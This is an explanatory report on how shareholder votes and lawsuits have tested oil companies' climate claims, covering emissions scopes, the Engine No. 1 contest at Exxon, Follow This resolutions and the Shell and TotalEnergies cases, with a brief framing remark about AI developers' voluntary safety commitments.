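# Shareholder activism and litigation as checks on oil companies' climate claims, and what they imply for AI developers' safety commitments

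## How can anyone outside an oil company hold it to its climate claims?

Since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, the large listed oil companies have described fuels as clean or low-carbon and set targets for their emissions, and several have promised to reach "net zero" by 2050. For most of that time these statements were voluntary, and no single regulator had the job of checking them. Investors, campaign groups, cities and consumers have tried to check them instead. Some vote as shareholders on who runs the company or what it should do. Others sue over what the company does or says. AI developers now publish commitments about the safety of their models that are also largely voluntary, so the oil companies' record is relevant to them too.

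### Who decides in a listed company

Shareholders of a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, elect its directors, usually at an annual meeting and with one vote per share. The directors sit as a board, which appoints the chief executive and sets strategy, including how much oil to look for, how much to spend on wind farms, and what to promise the public. A shareholder who dislikes the strategy can sell, ask the board to change it, or try to replace the board. Ordering the board to change it is harder, and in the United States mostly impossible.

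Shareholders rarely attend the meeting. They vote beforehand by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their votes as they direct. The company sends out the voting form and the document explaining it, so what it is required to print in them matters a good deal.

Individuals cast only a minority of the votes in a large company. Savers and pension schemes put their money into funds, whose managers buy the shares and usually cast the votes. The biggest are the index-fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Their main funds track a market index, so they hold nearly every listed company and cannot easily sell one whose plans they dislike. A campaigner with a few thousand dollars of stock can start a vote on an oil company's climate policy, but the fund managers largely determine the result.

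### Whose emissions count

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own operations, which for an oil company include wells, flares and refineries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat they buy. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers to customers, including those released when customers burn the fuel.

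For an oil company that last item swamps the rest. The French company TotalEnergies, in its *Sustainability & Climate 2026 Progress Report* (2026), put its 2025 emissions at 32 million tonnes in Scope 1, 1 million in Scope 2 and 335 million from customers' use of its products. Customers therefore account for about 91% of the three figures together. The share moves a little with the accounting. The figures for Scopes 1 and 2 cover every site that TotalEnergies operates, in full, and no others. If the company instead counts its ownership share of each site, the two scopes come to 46 million tonnes and the customers' part slips to 88%. (Suppliers, investments and other links in the chain add roughly 70 million tonnes of Scope 3, by the company's own estimates.)

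Most of Shell's emissions also come from its customers, around 90% according to Insurance Journal. The total was about 1.1 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the company's annual report (Nasralla, 2026), more than twice Britain's emissions in 2024.

The first thing to check about any oil company's promise is which scopes it covers. Shell has an absolute target for Scopes 1 and 2, and its *Our climate target* says that meeting it will cut those emissions by about 42 million tonnes by 2030, compared with 2016. That is a large cut in what Shell itself releases, but a little under 4% of the 1.1 billion tonnes.

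Oil companies object that they do not decide how much petrol people burn, and that if one of them sold less, another would sell more. Judges have disagreed about this. In 2024, appeal judges in The Hague accepted a version of the objection, as TRT World reported in *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell*. They reasoned that Shell could meet a Scope 3 order by no longer reselling other firms' fuel, and that other traders would take over the business. In June 2026, Paris judges took nearly the opposite view of TotalEnergies. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026), they reasoned that oil is extracted only to be burned and that the company can influence its customers' emissions.

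For customers' emissions, both companies prefer a target for carbon intensity, the average amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of energy sold. Intensity can fall while total emissions rise. Suppose a company sells 100 units of energy, all of it fuel that emits 70 grams per unit. It then raises its fuel sales to 110 units and adds 40 units of wind power, which for simplicity emits nothing. Total emissions rise by 10%, from 7,000 grams to 7,700, and intensity falls by 27%, from 70 grams per unit to about 51.

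TotalEnergies' emissions intensity has fallen by nearly 19% since 2015, and its customers' emissions have fallen from 410 million tonnes to 335 million. But the company plans to keep cutting intensity until 2030 while raising its oil and gas production by about 3% a year, so the two measures may well diverge.

"Net zero" means that removals balance whatever emissions remain, for instance when forests or machines take the same quantity of carbon dioxide out of the air. Many corporate pledges rely on offsets for this balance, which means the company pays for cuts or removals elsewhere and subtracts them from its own total. A company can use the phrase without specifying which scopes it means or how much it intends to offset.

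TotalEnergies has changed the scope of its climate aims more than once. In 2020 it aimed for net zero at the sites it operates worldwide, and across all three scopes only in Europe. In 2021, after talks with some shareholders, the board extended the ambition to all three scopes everywhere, "together with society". The 2026 report keeps the general ambition of carbon neutrality but sets out a 2050 aim only for the operated sites. The company now offers its customers energy with a lower carbon intensity "year after year".

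### Descriptions, targets and plans

It helps to separate three things that an oil company may say, because people often argue about them as if they were one.

A description is a claim about the present, such as that gas is "clean energy" or that petrol is "carbon neutral", so it is true or misleading on the day the company publishes it. Checking it requires knowing what the product emits, what the company is comparing it with, and what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean. Most of the trouble comes from the wording, because anyone can measure whether gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burnt, but the meaning of "clean" depends a good deal on the reader.

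To assess a target such as "net zero by 2050", outsiders can examine the circumstances in which the company announced it: whether anyone had worked out how to meet it, whether the directors meant it, and whether the company was then signing contracts that conflicted with it. Lawyers usually ask whether the statement had a reasonable basis. Nobody can prove in 2026 that the target is false, and missing it in 2050 would not make it a lie today, since companies often miss honest targets.

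Unlike a bare target, a plan has steps with dates and money attached, so outsiders can check whether the company has taken the steps so far and whether taking all of them would be enough to reach the target. Spending is useful to check. By TotalEnergies' own figures, low-carbon energy received $3.5 billion of its $17 billion of net investment in 2025, down from $6 billion of $17 billion in 2023. These figures don't show that any of the company's statements was untrue, but they give readers information about the plan that the phrase "fully engaged in our transition strategy" leaves out.

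European law has begun to make it awkward for a company to have a climate target without a plan. TotalEnergies reads the EU's reporting standards as requiring a company that sets a "net zero" target to adopt a transition plan and explain how the plan fits with 1.5°C of warming. It argues that scientists now consider 1.5°C out of reach, so it "is not in a position to adopt a transition plan" as the standards define one, and therefore cannot set net-zero targets as the standards define them. The company changed its wording once the law tied "net zero" to a plan. The change may be a candid response to an outdated rule, or it may be a retreat.

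### Five routes

An outsider who thinks a company is not living up to its climate statements has five main ways to challenge it. The details vary by country, and the table gives only the usual form of each.

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board election | A shareholder who nominates candidates and can pay to canvass the other shareholders (a proxy contest) | Nothing to a judge; enough shareholders must prefer the new candidates | Seats on the board, and with them a say in strategy |
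| Shareholder resolution | In the US, an owner of as little as $2,000 of stock for three years; thresholds differ elsewhere | Nothing to a judge; a majority must vote for it | Usually a request that the board may decline |
| Suit against directors | A shareholder, who sues on the company's behalf (a derivative claim) and often needs a judge's permission first | That the directors broke their duties to the company, which leave them wide room for judgement | An order or declaration against the directors, or damages, which go to the company |
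| Suit for breach of a duty to the public | Campaign groups, residents or cities, if the court accepts that they have enough at stake | That the company owes such a duty, under a statute or a general standard of care, and that its conduct or its plan falls short | An order to change conduct, for instance to cut emissions or rewrite a plan |
| Suit over a misleading statement | Consumers and their associations, competitors, investors who traded on the statement, regulators | That the statement was false or likely to mislead; for a target, that it had no reasonable basis | Withdrawal or correction of the statement, fines, damages |

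Shareholder resolutions are the cheapest of these checks. American ones are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously, according to *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026). They are cheap because Rule 14a-8, a securities rule, requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its own voting materials. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, proposed abolishing the rule in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, a shareholder could still bring a proposal to the meeting, but would generally have to prepare and send out separate voting materials unless state law or the company's own documents filled the gap.

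A court may limit who counts as "the public" in the fourth row. When Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups sued Shell, the judges let them act for present and future residents of the Netherlands. The interests of the world's population were too diffuse to bundle into one action, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Milieudefensie v Shell* explains. Claimants have also begun to seek orders for specific, preventive conduct rather than overall outcomes, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*.

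A suit over a misleading statement is the only route that requires anyone to decide whether what the company said was true. The other four routes are about conduct. Shareholders can keep or replace a board whether or not it has been honest. In 2021, Dutch judges ordered Shell to cut its emissions because of what it was doing to the climate, and the order would have made sense even if Shell had never published a target.

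Published claims can still be evidence in a lawsuit about a company's conduct, and they do not always hurt the company. TRT World reported that the appeal judges in The Hague noted that Shell's own targets for Scope 1 and 2 emissions already matched the campaigners' demands.

Suits over misleading statements are also limited, because a company that loses must stop making the statement and may have to pay, but does not have to cut its emissions. A company can avoid the next suit by saying less about the climate and carrying on as before.

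### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- April and May 2015: shareholders of BP and then Shell vote, with the boards' support, for resolutions that ask for fuller climate reporting.
- June 2015: a court in The Hague orders the Dutch state to cut national emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.
- December 2015: governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
- March 2017: France enacts its duty of vigilance law, which requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan against serious harm to people and the environment.
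- May 2017: a majority of votes at Exxon back a resolution for a report on climate risk, against the board's advice.
- 2019: Milieudefensie brings its case against Shell, with more than 17,000 Dutch citizens in support, by the count in TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* (2024).
- December 2019: a New York judge rejects the state's claim that Exxon misled investors about the cost of climate rules.
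- 2020: three French environmental groups sue TotalEnergies (then Total) over its vigilance plan.
- 26 May 2021: the Hague District Court orders Shell to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019.
- 26 May 2021: on the same day, Exxon's shareholders elect candidates of a small fund, Engine No. 1, to the board.
- July 2023: the High Court in London refuses the environmental law group ClientEarth permission to sue Shell's directors.
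- January 2024: Exxon sues two of its own shareholders to keep their climate resolution off the ballot.
- 12 November 2024: the Hague Court of Appeal overturns the 45% order but finds that Shell does have a duty to reduce, as Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) sets out.
- October 2025: a Paris court finds that TotalEnergies misled consumers about its climate ambitions.
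- April 2026: Milieudefensie files a further suit against Shell, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Shell faces potential legal action*.
- 22 May 2026: the Dutch Supreme Court hears Milieudefensie's appeal over the 45% order, with a decision likely in early 2027, by Insurance Journal's account.
- 25 June 2026: a Paris court rules that TotalEnergies' vigilance plan must cover customers' emissions and gives the company six months to revise it.
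- August 2026: SEC staff announce that they will no longer answer companies that ask to leave a shareholder proposal out, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) records.
- 16 September 2026: the SEC proposes to rescind Rule 14a-8.

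## How did a small fund win three seats on Exxon's board, and what changed?

Engine No. 1, a San Francisco investment firm with about $250 million in assets, wrote to Exxon's board on 7 December 2020, six days after it announced its launch. The firm's founder, Chris James, had made his money investing in technology companies. Charles Penner, who led the campaign, had run similar fights at another hedge fund and had been thinking about Exxon for some time, according to The New York Times' *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021).

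In the letter, the fund made four demands, which it repeated in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders the following March (Engine No. 1, 2021). It wanted new directors with a record of success in energy, and stricter tests for capital spending, so that projects would pay off at lower oil prices. It also wanted executive pay that followed shareholders' returns more closely, and a strategic plan to explore growth areas, including "more significant investment in clean energy", but it did not ask Exxon to produce less oil.

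### From the letter to the vote

Six weeks of talks followed. By the fund's account, an adviser to Exxon offered on 14 January to let it comment on the company's coming announcements and take some credit for them, but added that Exxon did not intend to appoint its candidates or even to meet them. On 22 January the two sides held a video call, with Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, and its lead independent director, Kenneth Frazier, on one end. Frazier said the candidates did not meet the board's criteria, which amounted to having run a very large company. Penner insisted on all four. Five days later the fund formally nominated them:

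- Gregory Goff, former chief executive of the oil refiner Andeavor
- Kaisa Hietala, who had built up the renewable fuels business of the Finnish company Neste
- Alexander Karsner, a former US assistant secretary of energy who worked at X, Alphabet's innovation lab
- Anders Runevad, former chief executive of the wind turbine maker Vestas

In February Engine No. 1 disputed Woods's claim to employees that Exxon's new emission plans for 2025 were "consistent with the goals of Paris". It said Exxon's method left out most of the company's emissions. It later added that lower emissions intensity could not put Exxon on a Paris path while growing production pushed total emissions up. That argument appeared in a document quoted in a press article, which the fund filed as a *Schedule 14A*. Exxon told shareholders not to be "deceived by a months' old hedge fund" with a vague plan.

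Exxon also made concessions, though not to Engine No. 1. It added three directors it chose itself, including the activist investor Jeffrey Ubben, and set up a business called Low Carbon Solutions with $3 billion to invest through 2025 (Dunn and Mellor, 2021, *ExxonMobil faces historic loss in proxy shareholder battle*). That satisfied D.E. Shaw, a much bigger hedge fund that had also been pressing for change, but the large public pension funds of California and New York State still backed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates. Of the two firms that advise institutions on how to vote, ISS recommended three of the candidates and Glass Lewis recommended two.

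The shareholders met online on 26 May 2021. Partway through, Exxon called a one-hour recess, saying it needed to count votes, and both sides spent the hour telephoning investors. Engine No. 1 (2021) accused the company of "using corporate machinery for its own purpose". That afternoon Woods conceded seats to Goff and Hietala. The vote on Karsner was so close that the result came a week later. Three of Exxon's directors lost their seats, including Wan Zulkiflee, a former head of Malaysia's state oil company, whom Exxon had appointed only that winter to try to avoid the contest.

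### Why 0.02% of the shares was enough

According to its own filing, the fund bought 917,400 Exxon shares between 9 November and 1 December 2020, and two of its candidates owned another 26,644. Exxon had about 4.23 billion shares, so the fund held 0.022% of the company, worth about $40 million when the campaign began. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) gives the stake as .002%, which is too small by a factor of ten.

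The campaign probably cost the fund between roughly $12.5 million and a little over $15 million. Two days after the vote, one person with knowledge of the campaign told The New York Times that it had cost over $15 million. A month later, people familiar with the number told Reuters it was roughly $12.5 million (Herbst-Bayliss, 2021, *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon with just $12.5 million*). The often-quoted $30 million is the fund's estimate in its March proxy statement, when it had spent $2.83 million. Exxon had planned to spend $35 million on top of its usual costs for a meeting. The fund saved money by focusing on big institutions, which it could reach by video call because of the pandemic, and by mailing little.

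The fund could win seats with a small stake because of how contested board elections work. Sixteen candidates, twelve from the company and four from the fund, stood for Exxon's twelve board seats. Each share carried one vote for each seat, and the twelve candidates with the most votes in favour won, even without a majority. A shareholder who disliked a candidate could only withhold a vote, which added nothing to anyone's total.

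Exxon sent shareholders a blue voting card listing its twelve candidates. The fund sent a white card listing its own four and eight of Exxon's, so that its supporters could fill every seat. Only the latest card a shareholder returned would count. American rules have since changed, and each side's card now lists all the candidates. The eight Exxon candidates on both cards were safe, with about 2.7 billion votes or more apiece. The other eight candidates competed for the remaining four seats. ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021) gives the certified totals, and *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, by Ball, Miller and colleagues, gives the managers' choices.

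| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes for (millions) | Backed by | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Yes |
| Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | BlackRock, Vanguard | Yes |
| Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | BlackRock, State Street | Yes |
| Kandarian | Exxon | 1,173 | None of the three | Yes |
| Oberhelman | Exxon | 1,145 | None of the three | No |
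| Wan Zulkiflee | Exxon | 1,100 | None of the three | No |
| Palmisano | Exxon | 1,098 | None of the three | No |
| Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | None of the three | No |

Adding the votes for and withheld from each candidate gives a rough count of the shares voted on each card, about 1,665 million on the fund's white card and 1,178 million on Exxon's blue card. The fund's card therefore accounted for about 59% of the shares voted. Most of the shareholders who used it did not support the fund's whole slate, and 82% of the white-card votes were withheld from Runevad.

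According to Ball and colleagues, BlackRock held about 283 million Exxon shares at the end of March and Vanguard held 349 million. Business Recorder's *BlackRock backs dissident's nominees in rebuke to Exxon* reported that State Street held 5.7%, which comes to about 241 million shares. Together the three managers held 21% of all Exxon shares but 31% of those voted in the election of directors, because a third of the shares weren't voted.

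Karsner beat Oberhelman by 72.7 million votes, so either BlackRock or State Street could have kept him off the board simply by withholding. A switch of cards would have had a much larger effect, since it would also have added votes to Exxon's candidates. Suppose BlackRock had returned the blue card. Hietala, the fund's strongest candidate, would have dropped to about 1,228 million votes, and Palmisano, Exxon's weakest, would have risen to about 1,381 million. All four of Exxon's contested candidates would have kept their seats and the fund would have won none. The same is true of Vanguard. If only State Street had switched, Goff alone would have got through. (These sums assume that each manager voted everything it held at the end of March, which is roughly right at best.)

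The fund's own 917,400 votes did not change the outcome for any seat. It needed shares only to nominate candidates, and after that it needed money to canvass other shareholders and an argument that the big asset managers would accept.

Individual investors held about 47% of Exxon, an unusually high share for so large a company. Those who voted tended to favour the company's candidates, so if a big asset manager had not backed the fund, it could not have made up the lost votes by appealing to individual investors.

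### Did poor returns or the climate win the votes?

The campaign combined two arguments that a shareholder could accept separately. One was that Exxon had invested badly, which could persuade even an investor with no interest in global warming. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) reports that Exxon's market value had halved since 2010 while its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion. In 2020 it lost $22.4 billion. Over three, five and ten years, its shareholders had earned less than those of BP, Chevron, Shell and Total. The fund calculated that Exxon was investing in reserves that would make money only with oil above $87 a barrel, compared with $47 to $60 for its rivals.

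The other argument was that Exxon had planned only for oil demand to keep rising. It intended to put $3 billion, or 2.4%, of its $125 billion in capital spending through 2025 into hydrogen and carbon capture. If governments kept their Paris Agreement promises, demand would fall, and the barrels that were most expensive to produce would become worthless first. Exxon's costly reserves, already a poor investment in an ordinary year under the first argument, would therefore be a worse one if climate policy worked.

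The climate argument has a weakness with investors, who discount distant losses. At 6% a year, a dollar lost in 2050 counts for less than 20 cents in 2021. Penner's answer for index-fund managers was that energy companies made up only about 3% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, so an index fund should care mostly about what a warmer climate would do to the other 97%. On that reasoning, a fund might even want Exxon to earn less if the rest of its portfolio gained more.

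The managers did not give that reason for their votes. BlackRock said it was worried about Exxon's strategic direction and long-term financial performance, and wanted directors with energy experience who could help with the energy transition. Vanguard gave similar reasons but put more emphasis on the board's mix of skills. A State Street executive told Van Wert that his firm was "not prescriptive on strategy". ISS noted that this was the first contest at a large American company to focus on the energy transition, but concluded that the core of the fund's case was operational performance.

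The managers' voting history also suggests that the climate argument alone would not have been enough. Between 2015 and 2019, BlackRock and Vanguard supported fewer than 5% of shareholder resolutions on environmental, social and governance matters. Penner knew this and presented the contest to them as being about a failing board.

The votes for individual candidates are weak evidence of whether shareholders wanted Exxon to move into renewables. Runevad, the wind executive, came last of the four by a long way, but Hietala, who had made her name in renewable fuels, came first. The asset managers may just have thought that four new directors out of twelve was too many.

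Other votes on the ballot suggest that shareholders were not concerned only about returns. Engine No. 1 urged them to reject the executives' pay, but 88.6% of votes approved it. A proposal for an independent chair got 23%. Two climate resolutions did better, with 64.2% supporting a report on whether Exxon's lobbying fitted the Paris goals and 49.4% supporting an audited report on what a steep fall in oil demand would do to its finances. If returns had been shareholders' only concern, the pay vote should have gone worse for Exxon than the climate resolutions did.

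Van Wert concludes instead from these figures that climate proposals do well when their sponsors present them as questions of governance. He contrasts the 64.2% vote with the roughly 5% for a resolution asking Exxon to account for the costs and benefits of its voluntary environmental work. The comparison is weak evidence, because shareholders could have supported that resolution just as easily whether they thought the company was doing too much or too little.

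Most plausibly, poor returns persuaded the big asset managers to replace directors, and the climate argument influenced which kind of director they wanted. In February the fund had attacked Exxon's claim that its plans were consistent with the Paris Agreement, but shareholders never voted on whether that claim was true.

### What Exxon did afterwards

Three directors on a board of twelve need the votes of four others to pass any decision. The fund had warned of this in its proxy statement, saying it could not guarantee that its candidates would be able to put their ideas into practice.

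Some things did change. Federated Hermes' *ExxonMobil* (2021) reports that Exxon told the investment manager it was talking to shareholders more. Exxon promised net-zero emissions by 2030 from the sites it operates in the Permian Basin, the large oil field in Texas and New Mexico. It hired a finance chief from outside the company. It also announced $15 billion of low-carbon investment over six years, or about $2.5 billion a year, up from about $600 million a year in the plan it had offered during the contest.

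Exxon later raised its low-carbon budget, saying in December 2024 that it was pursuing up to $30 billion of investment between 2025 and 2030, but a year later it cut the figure to about $20 billion. The company has never accepted a Scope 3 target. Support for a resolution in favor of one fell from 28% of votes in 2022 to 11% in 2023, according to ESG Investor's *Exxon Exits*.

Oil and gas remained Exxon's main business and grew. In May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Permian producer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights put Exxon's Permian output at 500,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day at the time of the contest and 1.3 million after the purchase, with 2 million projected for 2027. Much of the increase to 1.3 million came from wells Pioneer was already running, so it reflected a change of ownership more than additional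 production. The projected rise to 2 million would be new production.

The three directors raised no public objection to the purchase. They had to stand for election every year, and by 2024 Exxon was nominating them. That year Goff won 96.4% of the vote, Hietala 96.7% and Karsner 95.4%, according to PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil*. The result suggests that the company had accepted them, but in the same year it was suing two shareholders over a climate resolution.

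Engine No. 1 moved away from this kind of campaign. A month after the vote, it launched an index fund with the ticker VOTE, which would hold shares in large American companies and use its votes to influence them. *Exxon and Engine No. 1* (Ervine, 2023) noted that two years after the vote, the firm had not run another campaign like the one at Exxon. When Exxon announced the Pioneer deal, a spokesman for the fund said, "We need oil and gas in the short-term", and James told the Financial Times that he had never considered himself an activist investor. In January 2025, the firm joined Chevron and the turbine maker GE Vernova in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for American data centres.

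The finances of the campaign may explain part of this. With 0.022% of Exxon's shares, the fund would receive only 0.022% of any value it created. To earn back $12.5 million through its shares alone, it would have had to raise Exxon's market value by about $58 billion, nearly a quarter of what the company was then worth. The fund had said it might ask Exxon to reimburse its costs if it won. Without reimbursement, it needed some other return. In *The Illusion of Success*, Sharfman (2022) calls the campaign a distraction from climate action by governments and argues that the only apparent gain was publicity for the index funds the firm wanted to sell. Publicity is valuable to a new firm, but few others could expect as much of it from a second contest.

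### Did the new directors change the company?

Andrew Logan of Ceres, an American network of investors concerned with sustainability, thinks the campaign had "a material impact" on Exxon's approach to the climate and opened up an insular culture. He told ESG Investor that the company had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions, and had never let investors, even the largest, meet the board.

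The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the excitement of 2021 was misplaced, citing Exxon's Permian expansion and its purchase of Pioneer. Andrew Behar of As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, said the fund had made no "discernible difference" to how Exxon was addressing climate change. InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2023 that Exxon was still working against climate policy, two years after a shareholder proposal asking it to report on its climate lobbying won 64% of the vote.

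These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Logan is describing whose views get heard at Exxon and the critics are describing what Exxon produces. Exxon announced its emission plans for 2025 in the last quarter of 2020, before any new director arrived, so the threat of losing seats, or pressure from earlier years, may have caused some of the changes that Logan credits to the campaign. The critics, meanwhile, hold the fund to a promise it did not quite make. In its proxy statement, the fund asked for projects that could be profitable at low oil prices and for a proper look at clean energy. Exxon could buy Pioneer and still meet the first demand if the wells were cheap enough to run.

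The rise in Exxon's share price is weak evidence of what its directors achieved. Engine No. 1 bought its shares in late 2020, near the end of the worst year in Exxon's recent history, and had made 20% by the end of June 2021. Oil prices were recovering over the same months and climbed much higher after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which raised the profits of every large producer. To credit the directors with the rise, one would have to show that Exxon did better than similar companies for reasons related to the board.

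High oil prices also make it difficult to show that the directors failed. Almost any board will want to pump more oil when it is expensive, and nobody knows how much more the old board would have spent. The nearest comparison is with Exxon's American rivals Chevron and Occidental, which had no directors from Engine No. 1 and also announced large purchases of oil companies in late 2023. On that evidence, three seats out of twelve did not make Exxon's response to high prices look much different from its competitors'.

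## What do climate resolutions ask for, and what have they achieved?

A shareholder resolution costs far less than a contest like the one at Exxon, and its sponsor can try again every year. Other investors can also support it more easily, because they can vote for it and still re-elect every director.

### Three requests and a counter-offer

The mildest request is for disclosure. In 2026 Follow This, a Dutch campaign group that buys oil shares to file resolutions, drew up one for BP. According to PRI's *Strategy disclosure for declining oil and gas demand*, the group asked for a report on how the company would create value for shareholders if demand for oil and gas fell. BP could have published such a report without changing any of its plans.

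Other resolutions ask the company to set a target. Until 2024, Follow This mostly filed resolutions of this kind, focusing on Scope 3 emissions. In 2023 it asked Shell's shareholders to support aligning the company's 2030 target for customers' emissions with the Paris Agreement, without specifying how Shell should meet the target.

A third group of resolutions concerns whether a company's spending fits its target, which investors usually raise as a question. In 2025 shareholders asked Shell to disclose whether its sales targets for liquefied natural gas and its new spending on gas were consistent with its promise to reach net zero by 2050. PRI's *Disclosure of LNG forecasts and investment alignment with climate targets* records 20.55% support. This was formally another disclosure request, but it came closest to testing a climate claim because Shell would have had to compare its promise with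 its budget.

Companies have responded with resolutions of their own. In a "say on climate" vote, the board asks shareholders to approve its climate plan, though the result is usually not binding. *Shell 'say on climate' vote set to fuel further campaigns* (Hinks, 2021) reported that 89% approved the plan at Shell's first such vote, in 2021, while 30% backed a rival resolution from Follow This for tougher targets. The two figures add up to 119%, so if turnout was similar on both, at least 19% of votes supported both resolutions, presumably from shareholders who thought the plan acceptable but too weak.

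The board could therefore claim a mandate from the same investors who were asking it to do more. According to Capital Monitor's *Big oil, climate change resolutions, Follow This*, the four largest British asset managers felt Shell and BP had misused these votes. In 2024, 22% of Shell's shareholders voted against its revised strategy.

### When a resolution binds the board

American state law puts directors in charge of managing a company, so shareholders nearly always word their proposals as requests, known as advisory, or precatory, resolutions. A board breaks no rule by ignoring one, even after a 90% vote, although shareholders may vote against the directors at the next election.

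British shareholders can instruct their board by passing a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. A judge can enforce a text that directs the company to publish something, but has very little to enforce if shareholders merely "support" a better target. When BP kept the 2026 resolution off its ballot, it argued that the text wasn't mandatory. Follow This disagreed, saying in *Your vote at the BP AGM will send a strong governance signal* that the text gave the board a clear direction to disclose specific information.

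### Ten years of votes

The table shows the share of votes for Follow This's resolutions, with figures above 10% rounded. A dash means the group had no resolution at that company's meeting.

| Year | Shell | BP | Chevron | Exxon | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.7% | – | – | – | |
| 2017 | 6.3% | – | – | – | |
| 2018 | 5.5% | – | – | – | |
| 2019 | Withdrawn | 8.4% | – | – | |
| 2020 | 14% | – | – | – | |
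| 2021 | 30% | 21% | 61% | – | ConocoPhillips 58%, Phillips 66 80% |
| 2022 | 20% | 15% | 33% | 28% | |
| 2023 | 20% | 17% | 10% | 11% | |
| 2024 | 19% | – | – | Withdrawn | |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | |
| 2026 | 13% | Excluded | – | – | Equinor 21% of independent shareholders |

Support for climate resolutions peaked in 2021, the year of the Exxon contest. The 61% vote at Chevron would have failed in London, where such resolutions need 75%.

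Energy Monitor (2023) compared the 2022 and 2023 votes because Follow This had filed almost identical resolutions at all four large companies. Support collapsed at Chevron and Exxon, barely moved at Shell, and rose slightly at BP. Investors had changed their minds, mainly in the United States, since a change in the wording can't explain that difference.

In 2026 Follow This and 21 institutions co-filed a resolution asking Shell only to disclose how its strategy would perform if demand fell. It received 12.7% of the vote on provisional figures, the lowest result since 2018, according to Morningstar's *Shell Faces Down Investor Challenge Over Climate Change Goals*. If shareholders had been rejecting the earlier resolutions mainly because they asked for too much, a milder request should have done better. The comparison is rough, though, because six years of changes in oil prices, politics and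 Shell's share register also affected the result.

In 2021, majorities of shareholders backed climate resolutions at three American companies, but the votes were advisory and the boards could choose how to respond. Phillips 66, a refiner, set a goal of cutting the emissions intensity of its products by 15% by 2030. Chevron adopted an intensity target that included customers' emissions, but it required a cut of only about 5% between 2016 and 2028. ConocoPhillips declined to set a Scope 3 target. None of the companies promised an absolute cut in the emissions from its products.

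### BP: 99% support and a change of course

BP's shareholders passed two climate resolutions with more than 98% of the vote, in 2015 and 2019. Shareholders proposed both and the board backed them, according to the Ethos Foundation (2026), a Swiss group that advises pension funds. The first resolution asked BP to report, among other things, on how its business would fare under different scenarios for energy demand. Climate Action 100+, an alliance of large investors in heavily polluting companies, proposed the second. That resolution directed BP to describe a strategy that the board considered, in good faith, to be consistent with the Paris goals, and to explain how it judged each important new investment against those goals.

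In 2020, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, BP went further than either resolution required. It said it would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, cutting output from about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to about 1.5 million. No other large oil company had made a comparable promise. Fortune (2024) cites BP under Looney as a case of investors winning concessions without winning votes. BP and Follow This agreed to draft a joint resolution for 2021, according to Follow This (2020), but the plan fell through, and the board opposed the resolution that Follow This then filed alone.

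In 2022, shareholders approved BP's climate plan with about 88% of the vote. Nine months later, in February 2023, with oil prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, BP reduced its planned cut in production from 40% to 25%. In February 2025 it dropped the cut and aimed for 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It also raised its planned annual spending on finding and producing oil and gas from $8.5 billion to $10 billion, according to the *Investor Bulletin* of the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), which researches heavy emitters and files shareholder resolutions at them. Shareholders got no new vote on the plan either time.

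In 2025, shareholders who objected did so by voting against the election of BP's chair, Helge Lund. The vote against him was 24.28%, up from about 4% the year before. According to PRI, AXA Investment Managers said it would oppose him because BP had revised its climate strategy and had not let shareholders vote on it. Follow This (2026) attributed the dissent to neglect of the 2019 resolution.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Lund had been the main backer of the 2020 plan, so investors who thought the plan a mistake also had a reason to vote against him. He had announced two weeks earlier that he would leave, so investors risked little by voting against him in protest. BP said in its *Response to Resolution 3 Voting Result at 2025 AGM* (2025) that investors' views had helped inform the choice of his successor, Albert Manifold. According to City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt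 over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*, BP had appointed Manifold on a promise to speed up its return to oil and gas exploration.

### What could a shareholder enforce?

BP accepts that the 2015 and 2019 resolutions bind it. Shareholders passed them as special resolutions, which made them part of the company's constitution, according to a board note reproduced in PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*. Under British company law, the constitution works like a contract between a company and its shareholders, and directors must follow it. If BP stopped publishing what the resolutions require, a shareholder could ask a court to order it to resume.

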